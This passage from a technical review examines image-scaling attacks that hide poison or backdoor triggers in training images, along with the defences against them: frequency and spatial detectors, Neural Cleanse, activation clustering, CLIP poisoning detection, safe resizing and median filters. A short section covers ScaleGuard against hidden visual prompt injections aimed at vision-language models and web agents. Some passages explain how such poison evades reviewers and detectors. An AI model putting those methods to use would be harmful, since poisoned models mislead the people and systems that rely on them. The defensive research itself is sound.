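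The 2023 study didn't run new attacks against the spatial methods, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work. Enlarging a picture uses each small pixel several times, which leaves no unread pixels to hide anything in. If the shrunken picture shows a wolf, the enlarged one will too. The repair filters had already withstood adaptive attacks in 2020, because an attack can only survive the repair if it also changes the neighbouring pixels, which makes the hidden picture visible.

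This argument is convincing for a wholly replaced picture, provided the comparison is sound. Quiring and Rieck's adaptive attack defeated a shrink-and-enlarge test because the test compared histograms, which discard the position of each pixel. A pixel-by-pixel measure such as PSNR discards much less information. The argument is weaker for small triggers. Quiring acknowledges that dividing a picture into patches may create a new weakness, for example to a trigger designed to spread over many patches. Even without such a trigger, the patch methods miss almost half of the altered images.

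Quiring therefore recommends combining frequency tests, for their accuracy, with spatial tests, for their resistance to evasion. Against attacks that replace the whole picture, a vote among the best four methods made no mistakes on the test images. For small triggers, the benefit depends on the voting rule. Two of the detectors in a three-member vote were frequency tests, so an attacker who evaded both would avoid detection whatever the patch method found. Raising an alarm whenever any detector does would keep the patch method's protection but cause more false alarms. The study reports no results for combined detectors under adaptive attack, and it doesn't show whether one image can evade both frequency tests.

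### A detector for hidden instructions

Attacks have shifted toward vision-language models, and recent detection work has too. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) introduces ScaleGuard, which checks pictures for written instructions that become readable only at a small size. It compares the text found in a 512-pixel version of a picture with the text found in nine smaller versions, one for each combination of three sizes and three resizing methods. ScaleGuard rejects the picture if words missing from the large version appear consistently in the small ones.

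The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 matching harmless ones, then tested it on 70 of each. It rejected 28 of the attack images and none of the harmless ones. Many of the attack images it missed didn't work anyway. Without ScaleGuard, 43 of the 70 attacks succeeded, and with it 17 did. The researchers then let the attacker adapt once with access to ScaleGuard. Of the 40 new attack images, 17 would have succeeded without the detector. ScaleGuard rejected 11 of those 17 and none of the other 23, so 6 attacks succeeded.

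These figures depend on how strictly one judges whether a model has read the hidden words. Under a stricter rule, the success rate before the attacker adapted fell from 15.7% to 5.7%. The attacker also had only one round to adapt, and might do better with more.

ScaleGuard protects models already in use, and the researchers didn't test it on training data. It wouldn't detect a hidden wolf or black square, because it compares only text. The older detectors would probably miss the instructions that ScaleGuard finds, because those consist of broad patches of light and dark and don't need a grid of altered pixels. To catch both kinds of image, a team would need both kinds of detector. Running ScaleGuard over a large dataset could also be slow, because it reads each picture ten times, and the paper doesn't report how long that takes.

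### How many alarms would be real?

Half of the pictures in the 2023 tests were attacks, but almost none would be in a real dataset, so an alarm there would be less likely to indicate a real attack.

Suppose a million pictures include 1,000 with a hidden black square. Peak spectrum would catch 80.7% of them, or 807. It would also flag 1.07% of the 999,000 harmless pictures, or about 10,700. Only 7% of the roughly 11,500 alarms would be real. The table shows the same calculation for combinations of detectors in the study.

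| Rule for raising an alarm | Triggers caught | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum | 80.7% | 1.07% | 807 | 10,700 | 7% |
| Peak spectrum or targeted patch repair | 86.0% | 2.00% | 860 | 20,000 | 4% |
| Any of the best four methods | 87.1% | 4.88% | 871 | 48,800 | 2% |
| Majority of the best four methods | 72.7% | 0% in the test | 727 | 0 to about 10,000 | 7% to 100% |

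The last row has such a wide range because the test included only about 290 harmless pictures. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 290, so a result of zero is compatible with about 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless pictures. The same caution applies to the perfect scores for wholly replaced pictures. ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 4%.

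Peak spectrum's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be real in this example. To show with 95% confidence that a detector had reached that rate, researchers would need to run it on about 3,700 harmless pictures without a false alarm. Harmless pictures are easy to find, so this is one of the simpler gaps in the evidence to fill.

A detector can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. A team with plenty of data could discard all 11,500 flagged pictures and lose only 1.15% of its dataset. But those pictures might include an unusual number of fences, grilles and woven fabrics, which would matter for a model that has to recognise them. In a smaller collection, people could check every alarm. In the T-shirt experiment's training set of 14,041 pictures, peak spectrum would raise about 166 alarms, 16 of them real, if it caught the altered pictures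 at the same rate as the black squares. Human reviewers would raise about 35 times as many false alarms if they made errors at the rates in the survey by Kelly and colleagues.

A dataset publisher has a harder task than a company checking its own pipeline, because different users shrink the pictures to different sizes. The expected peaks move with the output size, so the publisher would have to repeat the frequency test for 224, 299, 512 and any other size it considers likely. Three tests, each with a false positive rate of 1.07%, could flag up to 3.2% of the harmless pictures. If the publisher has kept only resized copies, these tests can't detect the altered pixels, because their original grid is gone.

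The altered images that a detector misses may still be enough for an attacker. In the example with a million pictures, 193 altered images would remain after the team removed every flagged one. That is 0.02% of the dataset, half the share Yang and colleagues used to poison CIFAR-10. But the number of images an attacker needs varies so much between models and triggers that the team could not assume the remaining ones were harmless.

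## What can be detected after resizing or in the trained model?

An altered picture can pass every check on the full-size file, but its hidden content must appear once the picture is shrunk for the model to learn from it. Anyone who inspects the shrunken picture exactly as the model receives it will therefore see that content. If people can't recognise it as poison, software may still find traces of it in the trained model.

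### Auditing the model's inputs

To audit the resized images, the training program can save some of them just before they enter the model. A separate script with the same settings is not a reliable substitute, because a different library or version may read different pixels from the original image. The copies should be saved as PNG, since JPEG would change the pixels again. Many programs also shift and rescale pixel values after resizing, and the auditor has to undo that step for the images to look normal.

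Random cropping at full size makes the audit less reliable. In the earlier example, a crop lined up with the planted pixels only one time in 16, so an auditor who saves one version of each image would usually save a harmless one. Saving versions from several training passes reduces this problem.

The auditor then views each saved image beside its full-size original, which makes a mismatch such as a wolf beside a sheep easy to see. The viewing tool should shrink the original by averaging, because a tool that skips pixels might display a wolf there too. It should also draw the labels and boxes on the resized image. In the T-shirt attack, the resized image shows a person with no box around them, which an auditor would notice only if the boxes were drawn.

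Software can extend the label check to the whole dataset. A classifier trained on other data can flag images whose content doesn't match the label, such as a wolf labelled "sheep". For captioned pictures, a model like CLIP can score how well each image matches its text. The classifier must read the saved, resized images, because it might miss the mismatch if it loaded the full-size files and shrank them differently. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would also wrongly flag about 50,000 of a million harmless pictures, which someone would then have to review.

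### How many images to inspect

If 0.1% of a large dataset is altered, each randomly chosen image has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. The chance that a sample of 1,000 contains at least one altered image is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The table gives the same calculation for other shares. Yang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 at 0.04%, and 0.01% has been enough for CLIP.

| Share altered | Chance that 1,000 images include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
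|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.04% | 33% | 7,488 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

At one image a second, checking 2,995 images takes 50 minutes and checking 29,956 takes more than eight hours. Either is practical for a company training an important model. But the figures hold only if the auditor recognises every altered image. If 0.1% of images are altered, an auditor who recognises half of the altered ones has only a 39% chance of finding any in a sample of 1,000. Even when a perfect auditor finds nothing in a sample of that size, the result is compatible with up to 0.3% of the images being altered, or 3,000 in a million.

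### Which poisons people can recognise

A completely replaced picture is the easiest to recognise. A black square covered only 0.4% of the image in Quiring's tests, but it is clearly visible after resizing and appears in the same corner each time. An auditor who views the images in a grid has a good chance of noticing the repetition.

A faint blend is harder to detect, because the label is correct and a dog at 30% strength might pass for a reflection. Averaging the altered pictures can reveal the dog, because it is the same in each one while the cats differ. Suppose the pixel values in each original photograph have a standard deviation of 60. In one altered picture, the cat contributes variation of 0.7 × 60 = 42 and the dog 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the cats are unrelated, averaging fifty altered pictures reduces the cats' contribution to 42 / √50, or about 6, and leaves the dog's at 18.

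The auditor would first have to know which fifty pictures to average. In an average of all 5,000 pictures in the cat class, the fifty altered ones contribute only a hundredth of the result, so the dog is no longer visible. Some detectors use the trained model to find such groups of altered pictures.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A company normally tests a new model on labelled pictures kept out of training. Those pictures don't contain the trigger, so they don't set off the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) trained four models with and without a backdoor, using a white square as the trigger.

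| Task | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Success of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.88% | 98.54% | 99.90% |
| Traffic signs | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 98.14% | 97.50% | 97.20% |
| Faces, 65 people | 98.31% | 95.69% | 97.03% |

The last model lost 2.6 percentage points, but an owner would have no matching model trained on clean data to compare it with and might attribute the drop to the small training set.

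Test pictures from the same poisoned source may include some with the trigger and the attacker's label, in which case the test would count the backdoored answer as correct. The clean-label attack on a single dog photograph is practically undetectable with an accuracy test. Even if that photograph were among 10,000 test pictures, misclassifying it would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

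### Activation clustering

For each image, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. The last hidden layer's activations summarise the features on which the model bases its answer. The model may give a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons, so their activations can differ. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, trained a model on the suspect data, collected these activations and sorted them by label. They reduced each list to ten numbers and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each class into two groups.

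The algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues got the best results by retraining the model without a group, then using the new model to classify that group. They divided the number of images that got their given label by the number that got the most common other label. A result below 1 suggested poison. In their tests, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

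On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated altered and clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%. The method also made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned. These poisoning rates were high, partly because the researchers couldn't get the traffic-sign backdoor to work at 10% or less.

Chen and colleagues also suggested showing each group to a person as a mosaic or an average image. One of their mosaics, from a group labelled as speed limit signs, was full of stop signs with sticky notes. For an image-scaling attack, the software would have to build the mosaic from the saved resized images, because a mosaic of the original files might look harmless.

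Later results were less encouraging. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, leave clean and poisoned images poorly separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried the method on backdoors that arise without an attacker. It used the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate, and many clean sets scored at least as high as sets containing backdoor samples. Chen and colleagues had already found this score less reliable than retraining.

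### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used similar lists of numbers but looked for a single direction in which poisoned images differ from clean ones. For each class, their method finds the direction in which the images vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. If nine clean images lie at 0 and one poisoned image lies at 10, the average is 1, so each clean image scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 81. The method then removes the highest-scoring images from every class and retrains the model.

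Tests of the method on CIFAR-10 added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. Across eight highlighted attacks, the method removed every poisoned image in four when 250 were added and in five when 500 were added. The worst case left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the trigger's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

The defender has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from each class. With a limit of 250, it would discard 3,750 images from the ten classes, most or all of them harmless.

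A small number of poisoned images is also harder to separate. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if

‖μD − μW‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where μD and μW are the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. With 20 pictures in a class of 5,000, as in the *Checkerboard* attack, the distance rises to about 39σ. The method may work at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, a few poisoned images contribute little to the overall variation of a class, so they have less influence on the direction the method finds.

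### Rebuilding the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* needs the finished model and some correctly labelled clean pictures, but no poisoned data. A backdoor creates a shortcut, because one small patch can turn any picture into the target class. The software therefore searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly all pictures to it. In symbols, it minimises

ℓ(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

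The function A places a pattern Δ on image x in the area set by the mask m. The first term measures how far the model's output f is from class y, and the second penalises large patches. The weight λ balances the two terms.

An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. Suppose seven classes need patches of 10, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 20. Wang and colleagues multiply that 20 by 1.4826 to get about 29.7, then divide each patch's distance from the median by 29.7. The 10-pixel patch scores 80 / 29.7 = 2.7. They treat small patches scoring above 2 as suspicious.

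All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. The method also flagged 23 uninfected classes in one face-recognition model and one in another. Once defenders have rebuilt a trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues briefly trained each model on correctly labeled pictures with the rebuilt trigger, which reduced the original trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less.

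The search relies on the trigger being small. In the traffic-sign model, whose input is 32 by 32 pixels, triggers larger than 14 by 14 were no longer unusual enough to detect. Wang and colleagues point out that people can spot larger triggers more easily. Resizing weakens this safeguard because it can hide a large trigger in the training pictures. To use the backdoor, the attacker would still have to include the trigger in an input image, either visibly or hidden by resizing again.

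Detection also became difficult once more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoors. A trigger that works only on pictures of one class requires a separate search for every pair of classes. A full search of the most complex models could also take up to 17 days on the hardware of the time, although a shortcut reduced the search of the 1,283-person model from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

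### Finding poisoned pictures in CLIP's training data

These early methods mostly assumed a fixed set of classes and a fairly high share of poisoned data. Web-scale image-text data has captions instead of classes, and the poisoned share can be tiny. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 2.3 million captioned pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M. The researchers trained CLIP models on poisoned versions of the data and compared each picture's embedding with others in a random batch of 1,024.

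Poisoned pictures share a strong feature, the trigger, so the model places them close together and far from everything else. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch with one poisoned picture has a 90% chance of containing no other, in which case the poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are clean pictures that are far away. A low poisoning rate therefore helps the defender, although Huang and colleagues report that the detectors also work at rates up to 10%.

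One of their detectors, the simplified local outlier factor, measures isolation as

SLOF(q) = (1/k) · Σ [dist(q) / dist(o)]

Here dist is the distance from a picture to its k-th nearest neighbour, q is the picture under test, and o stands for each of q's k nearest neighbours in turn. If q is 0.8 from its 16th neighbour, and each of its 16 nearest neighbours is 0.4 from its own 16th neighbour, the score is 2. A picture in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

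The table shows this detector's results with two image networks. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned picture scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Poison | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: AUC | ViT-B-16: attack success | ViT-B-16: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, changed caption | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Small patch, correct caption | 95.0% | 97.1% | 19.0% | 71.5% |
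| Picture blended into the whole image | 75.9% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| One chosen picture, false captions | 100.0% | 99.96% | 100.0% | 98.5% |

Blends matter most here because resizing hides them so well at full size. The detector ranked them almost perfectly with ResNet-50 but did worse with ViT-B-16, where a simpler detector that used only the distance to the k-th neighbour reached 99.7%. The simpler detector was worse on some other poisons, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which to choose. The weakest result, 71.5%, is for a poison that ViT-B-16 barely learned.

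The last row is also relevant to image-scaling attacks. The attacker repeats one picture with captions about bananas, and anyone who opened the files could see that the captions were wrong. If the attacker hid the picture inside photographs of bananas, every caption would look right, but the embeddings would still come from the resized images.

Huang and colleagues then used a related detector to remove the 10% of pictures that looked most isolated, and retrained the ResNet-50 model. The success rate fell below 1% for all but two of the attacks, which were slightly above 1%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, though it was only about 17% to begin with. The filter was crude, since it removed about 230,000 pictures, while a poisoning rate of 0.01% means only 230 poisoned ones. Removing 1% was enough against the small-patch attack. Losing so many pictures did little harm partly because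 many were useless, such as notices saying that an image was no longer available.

Detection took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two older methods. But the defender must first train a model on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours for each attack. At the same speed, checking the five billion pictures listed in LAION-5B would take about three weeks on four processors, and training the model would take far more processor time. Hershkovitz still listed detection for internet-sized collections as a research gap in April 2026. Other researchers look for backdoors in the finished vision-language model, as in *Assimilation Matters* (2025).

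The detector also found a backdoor that nobody appears to have planted. The original dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Using a method based on *Neural Cleanse*, Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger that made their own model classify 92% of test pictures as the birthday cake. The same approach worked 99% of the time on a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger dataset. An alarm from these detectors therefore isn't proof of an attack, although the owner would want to fix the fault either way.

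### What a clean result leaves open

A detector can miss poison that lacks the feature it looks for. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) point out that methods that rebuild a trigger, or depend on its strong features, fail when the attack targets particular pictures and has no trigger. The dog-in-cat blend is such an attack. Huang and colleagues did detect a triggerless attack, but that attack repeated one picture in full, a much stronger signal than a faint blend into many different cat pictures.

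Setup mistakes can also cause a detector to miss poisoning. *Neural Cleanse* reports several cases in which incorrect settings led to poor detection. With image-scaling attacks, the resizing step is another possible source of error. Huang and colleagues suggest screening data with ResNet-50 and then training any other model on what remains. That works only if both models receive the same resized images. If the screening model takes a different input size, the hidden image may never appear during screening, and the detector will approve the harmless-looking image it receives instead.

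None of the detector experiments described here used poison hidden by resizing. Quiring and Rieck wrote in 2020 that general poisoning defences would have to run after downscaling, and left them outside their study. The detectors would probably perform about as well on poison hidden this way, since hiding it hardly changes what the model receives. Poisons that the original tests didn't cover would be harder to detect, such as very large triggers, or attacks on lane-finding models, which have no classes for activation clustering to divide. Quiring and Rieck published their poisoned images and code, and Chen and colleagues released their detector in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so a first test could reuse both.

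## Can the resizing step be made safe?

A team that controls its own training program can replace a resizing method that skips pixels with one that uses them all. An altered picture then shrinks to roughly what a reviewer sees at full size. This may require changing only one setting in one line of code, but it makes resizing somewhat slower and the resized pictures somewhat less sharp. It also doesn't show whether anyone planted altered pictures.

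### What a safe method has to do

Quiring and colleagues set two requirements for an ideal resizing method. It must read every pixel, so its kernel must be at least as wide as the scaling ratio (σ ≥ β). It must also give every pixel in the window the same weight.

Resizing can be unsafe even when it reads every pixel. When an image is shrunk by a factor of 4, a common bicubic kernel four pixels wide covers the whole row. But if the window's centre falls midway between two pixels, those two have weights of about 0.56 each and the outer two about −0.06, so an attacker can almost ignore the outer pixels.

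Area scaling meets both requirements. At a ratio of 4, it averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, giving each pixel a weight of 1/16. To lower every pixel in the resized picture by 100, the attacker has to lower every block's average by 100, and the smallest change that does so lowers every pixel in the source picture by 100. The mean squared error is then 10,000 and the PSNR is 8.1 dB, whatever the ratio. A larger source picture therefore doesn't help the attacker, although it does against nearest-neighbour scaling.

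A kernel that widens with the ratio comes close to this. At a ratio of 4, Pillow's bilinear kernel spans eight pixels, with weights of 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 32. The weights are unequal, but the windows overlap, so away from the edges every pixel contributes a total of 8/32, or 1/4, to the small row, as in area scaling. For example, a pixel with a weight of 7/32 in one window has 1/32 in the next, and a pixel with 5/32 has 3/32. To darken a large region of the small picture by 100, the attacker again has to darken the full-size region by 100 on average. Fine detail is even harder to plant, because neighbouring new pixels share source pixels.

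Pillow's widened bilinear kernel shrinks the altered row from earlier (0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200) to two pixels with values of about 143 and 164, close to the 150 and 150 that area scaling gives.

According to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), OpenCV's bicubic and Lanczos kernels still have a fixed width, so an OpenCV user needs to choose area scaling.

### Attacks on the safer methods

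Quiring and colleagues tested these methods with ImageNet photographs and the VGG19 model. The standard attack on Pillow damages the source picture so badly that people always notice, so the researchers tried a version that changed fewer pixels. They ran it on 120 pairs of pictures for each method, at ratios between 4 and 5. It never succeeded against bilinear scaling and succeeded once against bicubic (0.83%), in a picture that showed obvious traces of the target. For most pairs, the solver found no solution. Zero successes in 120 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5%.

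The standard attack doesn't work on area scaling, so the researchers designed two new ones. One spread the change over all the pixels in a block, and the other changed as few pixels as possible. Both produced the target every time, but the target was also visible in every full-size picture. The first attack had an average PSNR of 8.6 dB, close to the 8.1 dB in the example above, and the second averaged 6.7 dB. The second attack typically changed about half the pixels, and never fewer than about 28%.

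The researchers then let the attacker choose the source picture that best matched each target, and kept the 100 best pairs. The averages rose to 16 dB and 12 dB. The study counted an attack as a failure if it scored below 15 dB. The first average is slightly above that, so the conclusion that this attack failed depends on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures. They didn't repeat the user study for area scaling.

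All of these attacks replaced the whole picture. The argument from averages still applies to a small trigger or a faint blend. A black square in the small picture requires a dark patch of the same relative size in the full-size one. Area scaling keeps the attacker from using resizing to hide a trigger, but it doesn't remove one drawn openly, such as a yellow square on a stop sign. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* found that hidden words made of broad light and dark shapes also survive area scaling.

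Area scaling also doesn't prevent the reverse attack by Cakiroglu and colleagues, in which visibly different pictures become identical after resizing. At the whole-number ratios they studied, area scaling is the same as Pillow's box filter, which allowed such pairs at every ratio they could reconstruct.

### Repairing the pixels before resizing

Some teams can't change the resizing method, perhaps because it is part of a product they bought. For them, Quiring and colleagues designed two versions of the repair filter described earlier. Both run before resizing and replace the pixels that the resizing method will read.

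The window around each of these pixels is twice the scaling ratio in width and height, or 8 by 8 pixels at a ratio of 4. The filter ignores any other pixels in the window that the resizing method will read, since the attacker may have changed those too. The selective median filter replaces the pixel with the median of the remaining pixels, while the selective random filter replaces it with one of them chosen at random. Either filter removes the black pixels, so the altered row shrinks to 200, 200.

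The researchers applied the filters to attack images that had fooled both the model and the viewer, and none of the attacks worked afterwards. The table shows how often VGG19 returned to its prediction for the original source picture, and how often it kept its prediction for unaltered pictures.

| Resizing method | Median, attack images | Median, unaltered | Random, attack images | Random, unaltered |
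|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 100.0% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 100.0% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| TensorFlow nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 100.0% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| TensorFlow bicubic | 100.0% | 99.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 100.0% | 99.6% | 88.1% | 90.4% |

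The random filter works best with bilinear scaling, probably because averaging several repaired pixels evens out some of the noise. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies each randomly chosen value directly into the smaller image.

An attacker who knows about the median filter has to change about half of the pixels in a window, on average, to control the result. In the tests, the median filter withstood attacks until the attacker could change 40% of each window, and defeating the random filter required even more changes. Changing even 20% left clear traces, and most people who viewed the adapted images noticed the hidden class. Quiring and colleagues proved that their attack on the median filter makes the fewest possible changes when windows don't overlap, but the filter's actual windows do, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

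Both filters must target the exact pixels that the resizing method reads. If a library update changes which pixels those are, the filters may repair the wrong ones until someone adjusts them. The random filter also produces a different picture each time it runs, so an auditor can't reproduce what the model received unless the team saves the picture or the random seed.

### Blur and leftover traces

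Averaging softens fine detail that a model might use. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. It resized each one to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, hid another picture in it, and used TensorFlow to shrink it to 299 by 299 for the Inception V3 model. The table shows how often the model's first choice was correct for each picture.

| Pictures | Antialiasing | Visible picture recognised | Hidden picture recognised |
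|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Off | 86.9% | 0.2% (none present) |
| Unaltered | On | 85.0% | 0.2% (none present) |
| Altered | Off | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Altered | On | 82.1% | 0.3% |

Antialiasing reduced recognition of the hidden picture to chance and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about two percentage points. It also helped when the attacker had designed the altered files for a different size than the model used. When the same files were resized to 224 by 224 for VGG16, stray pixels from the hidden picture lowered that model's accuracy on the visible picture from 71.3% to 34.3%. With antialiasing, accuracy was 67.7%.

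A new model may lose less than two points of accuracy, because both models had already been trained. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that models can lose accuracy when images are decoded or resized differently in deployment than in training. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), for example, nearest-neighbour scaling turned one 6-by-6 test pattern completely black in Pillow and completely white in OpenCV. A team that chooses area scaling before training and keeps it in the finished product avoids this mismatch, though the blur could still reduce accuracy somewhat.

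The altered pictures in the table lost a further 2.9 points with antialiasing on, because averaging dilutes the planted pixels without removing them. Suppose an attacker has built a picture for nearest-neighbour scaling. One pixel in β² then comes from the target T, and area scaling returns approximately

X′ = (1/β²) · T + (1 − 1/β²) · S

with S here shrunk to the same size as T. This is the formula for the clean-label blend, with α equal to 1/16 at a ratio of 4 and 1/64 at a ratio of 8. Both are far below the 0.3 that Quiring and Rieck used to poison a model.

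Pictures built for bilinear scaling can leave more of the hidden picture behind. At a ratio of 4, OpenCV's bilinear method reads four pixels in every 16, so α can be as high as 0.25, which might be enough for a model to learn from. However, the full-size file contains the same blend, so a person viewing it from a normal distance would have a fair chance of seeing the hidden picture. At a ratio of 8, α falls to 1/16. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on these faint traces. A team worried about them could use the median filter, which removes the planted pixels instead of diluting them.

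### Speed

Reading every pixel takes longer. At a ratio of 4, area scaling reads 16 times as many pixels as nearest-neighbour scaling, and *Downscaling Attack and Defense* warns that antialiasing can be orders of magnitude slower for large pictures. The median filter's running time grows with the square of the ratio. For a 224-by-224 output from nearest-neighbour scaling, it sorts about 50,000 windows, each with roughly 60 pixels at a ratio of 4 and roughly 250 at a ratio of 8. The random filter makes about 50,000 choices at either ratio.

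The defences add a modest amount of processing time. Quiring and colleagues timed them on 2,000 pictures and found that they took almost a tenth of the time VGG19 needed to process a picture. A team that shrinks its dataset once and stores the result incurs this delay only once. The delay matters more when a training program resizes pictures again on every pass, since expensive processors may sit idle until the pictures are ready.

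Developers may therefore be tempted to turn off smoothing. NVIDIA's *Interpolation methods*, a tutorial for the DALI data-loading library, shows a warning that says linear resizing now applies antialiasing by default and gives the setting that disables it. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, disables antialiasing in DALI and torchvision for some of its tests. That is reasonable for comparing similar operations, but copying those settings into a training pipeline makes the pipeline vulnerable again.

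### Combining resizing with adversarial examples

A defense that blocks a hidden picture, such as the wolf, doesn't necessarily block subtler attacks on the resizing step. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao and colleagues combined resizing with adversarial examples, which need much smaller changes than planting a new picture does. They sent repeated queries to a trained system that shrank ImageNet pictures from 672 by 672 pixels to 224 by 224, and limited how much each picture could change.

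After 20,000 queries, one of their attacks succeeded on 53% of pictures when it targeted the model alone and on 90% when it also exploited OpenCV's bilinear scaling. The median filter lowered the latter figure to 67%, so it reduced the benefit of exploiting the resizing step but didn't remove it. Of the five added defences the researchers tested, only the random filter prevented such exploitation. The median filter and the three detection tests from *Decamouflage* still left the resizing step exploitable.

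The median filter works best when the attacker needs a pixel value far from its neighbors, as hiding a wolf usually requires. A small change stays within the normal variation of the surrounding pixels, so the median can shift toward it more easily. The random filter selects among the eligible pixels in the window with equal probability. Averaged over many runs, it weights those pixels equally, which is the property that makes area scaling safe.

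Gao and colleagues didn't poison any training data, and a contributor to a training set usually can't send thousands of queries to the model. But some poisons are also small changes, such as a faint blend or the checkerboard trigger described earlier. Quiring and colleagues used whole replaced pictures in their tests, which don't show how well the median filter removes a faint poison. Gao and colleagues conclude that systems should use resizing methods that are safe by design, but acknowledge that switching may require different libraries or even retraining, and may lower accuracy.

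Trail of Bits is more sceptical, arguing in a 2025 article that looking for the least vulnerable method isn't a robust defence, partly because implementations vary widely and attacks aren't limited to the three methods it studied. The warning is fair if a team relies on a method's name, since "bilinear" can mean a two-pixel kernel or one that widens as the picture is shrunk further. It is less convincing for area scaling, because the article describes no attack on area scaling and a team can check the weights directly. The article's advice not to shrink pictures at all is also impractical for a model with a small fixed input.

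### What prevention doesn't reveal

Quiring notes that prevention doesn't reveal that someone has manipulated the data. With area scaling, the attack image still shows a sheep after resizing, so training continues and nobody investigates the supplier. The file also stays in the dataset. If the team shares the dataset or later returns to a faster resizing method, the resized image can show the wolf again.

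Safe resizing also leaves wrong labels in place. If an attacker hides a yellow square in a picture of a stop sign and labels the picture "speed limit", safe resizing removes the square but not the wrong label. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiment, where the attacker altered 5% of the data, about 2,000 pictures would stay mislabelled. They would no longer teach the model a trigger, but they could make it less accurate. Clean-label attacks don't cause this problem, because their labels match the pictures that safe resizing produces.

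A team can get some of this information by shrinking each picture twice, once with its old method and once with area scaling. The altered row becomes 0, 0 with the old method and 150, 150 with area scaling, while the ordinary row used earlier (190, 195, 200, 205, 210, 205, 200, 195) becomes 190, 210 and 197.5, 202.5. A large difference between the two results is a reason to open the file. Like other whole-picture comparisons, this one would probably miss many small triggers unless the software checked small areas separately.

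### Datasets that someone else has already shrunk

Safe resizing comes too late if a supplier has already shrunk the pictures with a weak method. The stored copy of an altered sheep picture is then an ordinary picture of a wolf, and it still shows a wolf after area scaling shrinks it from 256 pixels to 224.

However, the hidden content is now visible, so a team can check the stored copies the same way it would audit a model's inputs.

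Much depends on which resizing method the supplier used. The img2dataset page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists area scaling as the default for shrinking and 256 pixels as the default size. A web dataset downloaded with those settings has already been through a safe resize. But developers can change both settings, and the saved pictures don't show which method produced them.

One customer of Roboflow, a company that prepares image datasets, had to work out its resizing method by trial and error. In the forum thread *How does Roboflow resize (stretch) its images?*, the customer reported training a model on pictures that Roboflow had resized to 640 by 640 and being unable to match the model's results outside the service. After trying several methods from Pillow and OpenCV, the customer concluded that Roboflow used OpenCV's area scaling. That is reassuring, but it is one user's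 inference, and a buyer would do better to get the method and library version from the supplier in writing.

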